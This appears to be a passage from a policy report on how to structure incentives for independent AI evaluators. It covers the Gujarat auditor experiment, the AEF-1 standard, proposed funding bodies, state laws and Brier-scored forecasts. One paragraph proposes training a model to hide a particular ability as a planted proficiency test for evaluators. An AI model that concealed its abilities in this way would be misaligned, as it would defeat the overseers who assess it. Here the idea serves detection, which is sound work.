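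The studies of stock analysts and credit raters also show that employers can reward accuracy even when they like good news. They can do so because earnings reports, defaults and later corrections show who was right. An AI company that wanted to reward its most accurate evaluators would struggle to identify them, because so few judgments about whether a model crossed a capability threshold have been confirmed or contradicted. It could much more easily tell which evaluators had delayed a launch.

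## Proposals for changing evaluators' incentives

Most proposals for changing AI evaluators' incentives are untested. The best available evidence comes from a study of pollution auditors in Gujarat, in which researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how often someone checked their work.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors every year to measure their air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required tests would cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping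 measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

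In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reforms reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining.

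About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

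The sample was too small to test each reform separately. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the money helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized that change. The repeat checks may also have helped by themselves, since auditors with a recently rechecked client became more accurate even at factories in the old system.

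### Which parts could work for AI

Governments could assign AI evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee, provided the fee covered the computing and staff time that good tests require. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organizations can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. With only two or three candidates, random assignment would do less to protect a company from a bad evaluator or the public from one friendly to the company. Assignment also does little if the company can refuse to give the chosen evaluator access.

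The repeat checks depend on a ground truth that AI evaluation usually lacks. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests one of them is wrong. A second AI evaluation team with the same tools could catch invented or careless results, but it could also miss the same hidden ability as the first. Paying evaluators more for agreeing with the second team would give them a reason to stick to standard methods.

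A retest with more time and better tools would be more useful. In the earlier hypothetical example, only one in ten misses came to light and the evaluator's alarm cutoff was 67%. If a team retested a random 20% of cleared models and found half of the missed dangers in them, about 19% of all misses would come to light and the cutoff would fall to 51%. If the team retested every cleared model, the cutoff would fall to 27%. Retesting would reduce misses, but it could rarely prove an alarm false.

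Evaluators could also be given test cases with known answers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, where examiners may not know which cases are simulated. For AI, a trusted group could train one model to hide a particular ability and another to lack it, then mix both into evaluators' ordinary work. This would reveal both misses and false alarms. However, evaluators who are good at finding planted abilities may be worse at finding those that emerge in normal training.

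The Gujarat reforms corrected auditors who were too lenient, so they provide little evidence about how to restrain evaluators who raise too many alarms. The factories also had reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator sometimes cut off polluters' water and electricity. AI companies have publicly responded to few outside findings, and making evaluators more honest might not change that.

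### AEF-1 and the open letter

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard's main conditions. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time, and they must be free to choose their methods and decide how to present the results. At a minimum, they should be able to put open-ended queries to the model.

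These conditions mainly target misses caused by short or restricted testing. But AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access, as Adan and colleagues note, so it does not help a group that a company has stopped inviting.

The checklist's rules on conflicts of interest also have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that evaluators must disclose whether they work for the company or a direct competitor, but that this check covers only current jobs, not ones they have just left or are about to take. During METR's November assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed these talks itself, so it was more open than the checklist required. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing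 interests from the previous 48 months.

An evaluator who hopes to join a company might go easy on it. But the credit raters described earlier became more accurate when banks were hiring, so banning such moves completely could remove an incentive to do good work. Requiring disclosure, and recusal during active job talks, would address the clearest conflict while preserving more of that incentive.

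Money from a competitor could encourage false alarms instead. AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman argues that it doesn't explicitly prohibit control by a rival. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced its work.

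The forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further than AEF-1 in some ways. It calls on companies to embed several evaluation groups, give them the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and allow them unfiltered communication with the board. The letter would let companies redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding.

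Secure funding would reduce the penalty for reporting bad news. But the AI Evaluator Forum doesn't specify who would provide the money, and no company has to accept the conditions. The proposed protection also covers only "reasonable" methods, so a company that dislikes an alarm could call the test unreasonable, and the letter doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

### Who pays and who chooses

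Several proposals would separate evaluators' income from the companies they judge. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the first contributors. That would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but the Forum, an industry body, would have a large role in setting up the fund. If contributions were voluntary, companies could also stop paying after several unwelcome alarms.

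The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one organization to accredit and fund evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would split these jobs between two bodies. One would decide who is qualified. The other, a separately governed administrator, would collect mandatory fees from companies, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for retests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

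A reserve like this could pay for the random retests that make misses easier to discover. But its administrator would become the evaluators' most important client and could have preferences of its own. If politicians appointed the administrator's leaders, evaluators might learn to avoid whichever error had most recently embarrassed the government. Assigning evaluations at random would limit this, because the administrator couldn't reward favored evaluators with more work.

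Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows how a company can fund its critics without paying them directly. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the board's first six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end one. This protects individual members quite well, but the board still depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low.

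None of these funds would give evaluators access to the models they need to test. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources they needed, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models, had at most partial independence. An AI company that no longer controlled an evaluator's salary could therefore still punish the evaluator for raising an alarm by restricting access to its models.

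Mandatory rotation would make evaluators less anxious to keep a client, since they would lose it anyway. But audit reports in Gujarat were unreliable even though, before the experiment, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped firms win work. In AI evaluation, rotation could also cause misses if a new team spent its first weeks learning what the old team already knew.

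Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. But experienced evaluators are scarce, and many have worked at AI companies. A two-year wait might leave auditors with nobody who has recent knowledge of how a company trains its models.

### What the law requires

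By October 2026, five American state laws dealt with independent AI evaluation or auditing, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They use the term "independent verification organization" for a body the state recognizes as qualified to assess AI systems.

| Enacted law | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Commissions a study of whether verification organizations would be useful | Enacted April 2026 |
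| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five verification organizations, which companies can use voluntarily | Enacted May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Creates a state process for designating verification organizations, but requires no developer to use one | Designation by 2028 |
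| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state | Registration by 2029 |

Only the Illinois law requires outside scrutiny of developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must commission compliance audits and publish summaries. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies. But each developer commissions its own audit, so it can presumably still look for a lenient auditor. A compliance audit also might not catch a miss, because a company can follow its safety policy and still misjudge a model.

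California's SB 813 is meant to improve the supply of evaluators, but it doesn't change who chooses them. Designated organizations must show expertise, independence and documented methods, which could help a company or customer recognize a careful evaluator.

In Connecticut, a company that passes an assessment can use it to support its defense in civil cases. This may persuade more companies to volunteer for assessment. It also makes a favorable finding more valuable, which increases the pressure on evaluators to provide one.

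The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo assessments every six months by organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary license that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A precautionary call would probably not meet such a high standard of proof.

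A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. This immunity would let an evaluator raise an alarm without fearing that the company would sue. But it would also prevent victims of a disaster from suing an evaluator who had carelessly cleared the model. If lawsuits accounted for half the expected penalty for a miss in the invented case, and the immunity left the penalty for a false alarm unchanged, the evaluator's cutoff for raising an alarm would rise from 67% to 80%.

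### Protected alarms and recorded dissent

A narrower protection would cover only good-faith alarms. Existing whistleblower laws protect some employees this way, and Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" for outside auditors and safety researchers who follow established best practices. If such a rule halved the expected penalty for a false alarm, the 67% cutoff for raising an alarm would fall to 50%. For the evaluator in the earlier example whose misses usually come to light, the cutoff would fall from 2.2% to 1.1%, producing more needless alarms. Whoever writes the rule therefore needs to know which error evaluators already fear more.

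If protection depends on following established practices, an evaluator who tries an unusual test would be the least sure of qualifying for it, even though that evaluator may be the only one to discover a new danger.

Recording dissent is meant to keep alarms from disappearing before they reach the people in charge. In its letter, the forum urges companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. A record helps most if evaluators write down their judgments before hearing anyone else's. In the earlier example of herding, separate submissions would have shown that the second evaluator's test pointed to danger.

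Evaluators could also use the record to protect themselves. They could add a vague warning to every report, which nobody would pay much attention to until a disaster, and then point to it afterward. Requiring each evaluator to give a probability would help with this. Managers may also remember who objected, a problem the company could reduce by letting only the board see the names.

### Scoring probability forecasts

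An evaluator's probability forecasts can be scored if a later retest shows whether the model had crossed the threshold. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if the model had crossed the threshold, and (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, if it had not.

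Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance of a crossing is 30%. If they report 30%, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If they play down the danger and report 10%, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.25. Exaggerating to 50% also gives 0.25.

Honesty gives the best expected score whatever the evaluator believes. If the evaluator's true belief is q and the report is r, the expected score is

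q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The evaluator's report doesn't affect the last term. The first term is smallest when r equals q, so exaggerating or understating makes the expected score worse.

The main difficulty is the retest. If a company retested only the models that evaluators considered risky, an evaluator could report a low probability to avoid being scored. The company would have to choose models for retesting at random, regardless of the forecast, and decide beforehand what result would count as a crossing. Evaluators would then be predicting the retest's result rather than whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the retest detects only half of real crossings and never wrongly reports one, an honest evaluator who sees a 30% chance of a crossing should forecast 15%. Readers would need to know this to interpret the forecast.

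The reward for honesty is also weak at low probabilities. Suppose society wants an alarm above 4.8%, and an evaluator who believes the chance is 6% reports 4% to avoid trouble. This worsens the expected score by only 0.0004, compared with 0.04 for reporting 10% instead of 30%. Even mild resentment from colleagues could outweigh the smaller loss. A logarithmic score penalizes confident misses more heavily, but the company would still have to tie the score to the evaluator's pay or promotion.

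Judging one person this way would take a long time. If an evaluator always believed 30% and reported 10%, researchers would need about 84 independent forecasts with known outcomes before the expected gap between that evaluator's score and an honest colleague's reached two standard errors. An evaluator may take part in only a few threshold calls a year. They could build a longer record by forecasting smaller questions with quick answers, such as whether another team will get a model to complete a particular attack. Skill at those questions may not fully carry over to forecasting rare and severe dangers.

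### Whether the penalties should be equal

An evaluator whose expected penalties for false alarms and misses are equal will raise an alarm only when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 50%. That threshold is far too high if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the earlier invented example, this evaluator would flag 46% of the dangerous models. The harm to society would be about 109 units per 100 models, compared with 41 for an evaluator whose penalties were proportional to the harm to society.

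Equal penalties for discovered errors can produce an even higher cutoff. If half of false alarms are discovered but only one in ten misses is, the cutoff would be 83%. To bring it down to society's 4.8%, the penalty for a discovered miss would have to be 100 times the penalty for a discovered false alarm.

With penalties that unequal, an evaluator could do careful work, honestly report a 3% chance of danger, and lose their career because the danger turned out to be real. Skilled people might avoid the job, and those who took it might raise so many alarms that managers stopped listening. People also disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and an evaluator's fear of dismissal is a poor way to settle the question.

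A better arrangement is to reward evaluators for honest probabilities and let a written policy account for the difference in harm between false alarms and misses. The Brier score treats overstatement and understatement equally, but using it doesn't commit anyone to a 50% cutoff for raising an alarm. If an evaluator reported an 8% chance of danger, a policy with a 5% cutoff would require an alarm. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide how much delay the danger justified. Kalkar and colleagues favor a similar division, in which evaluators gather the evidence and lawmakers decide which risks call for intervention.

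Executives could still set the cutoff too high, because delay hurts them while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. But they would have to choose the cutoff before seeing the results, and a regulator or a board could challenge it without proving that any evaluator had been dishonest. Evaluators would still need protection from managers who want them to report 4% instead of 6%.
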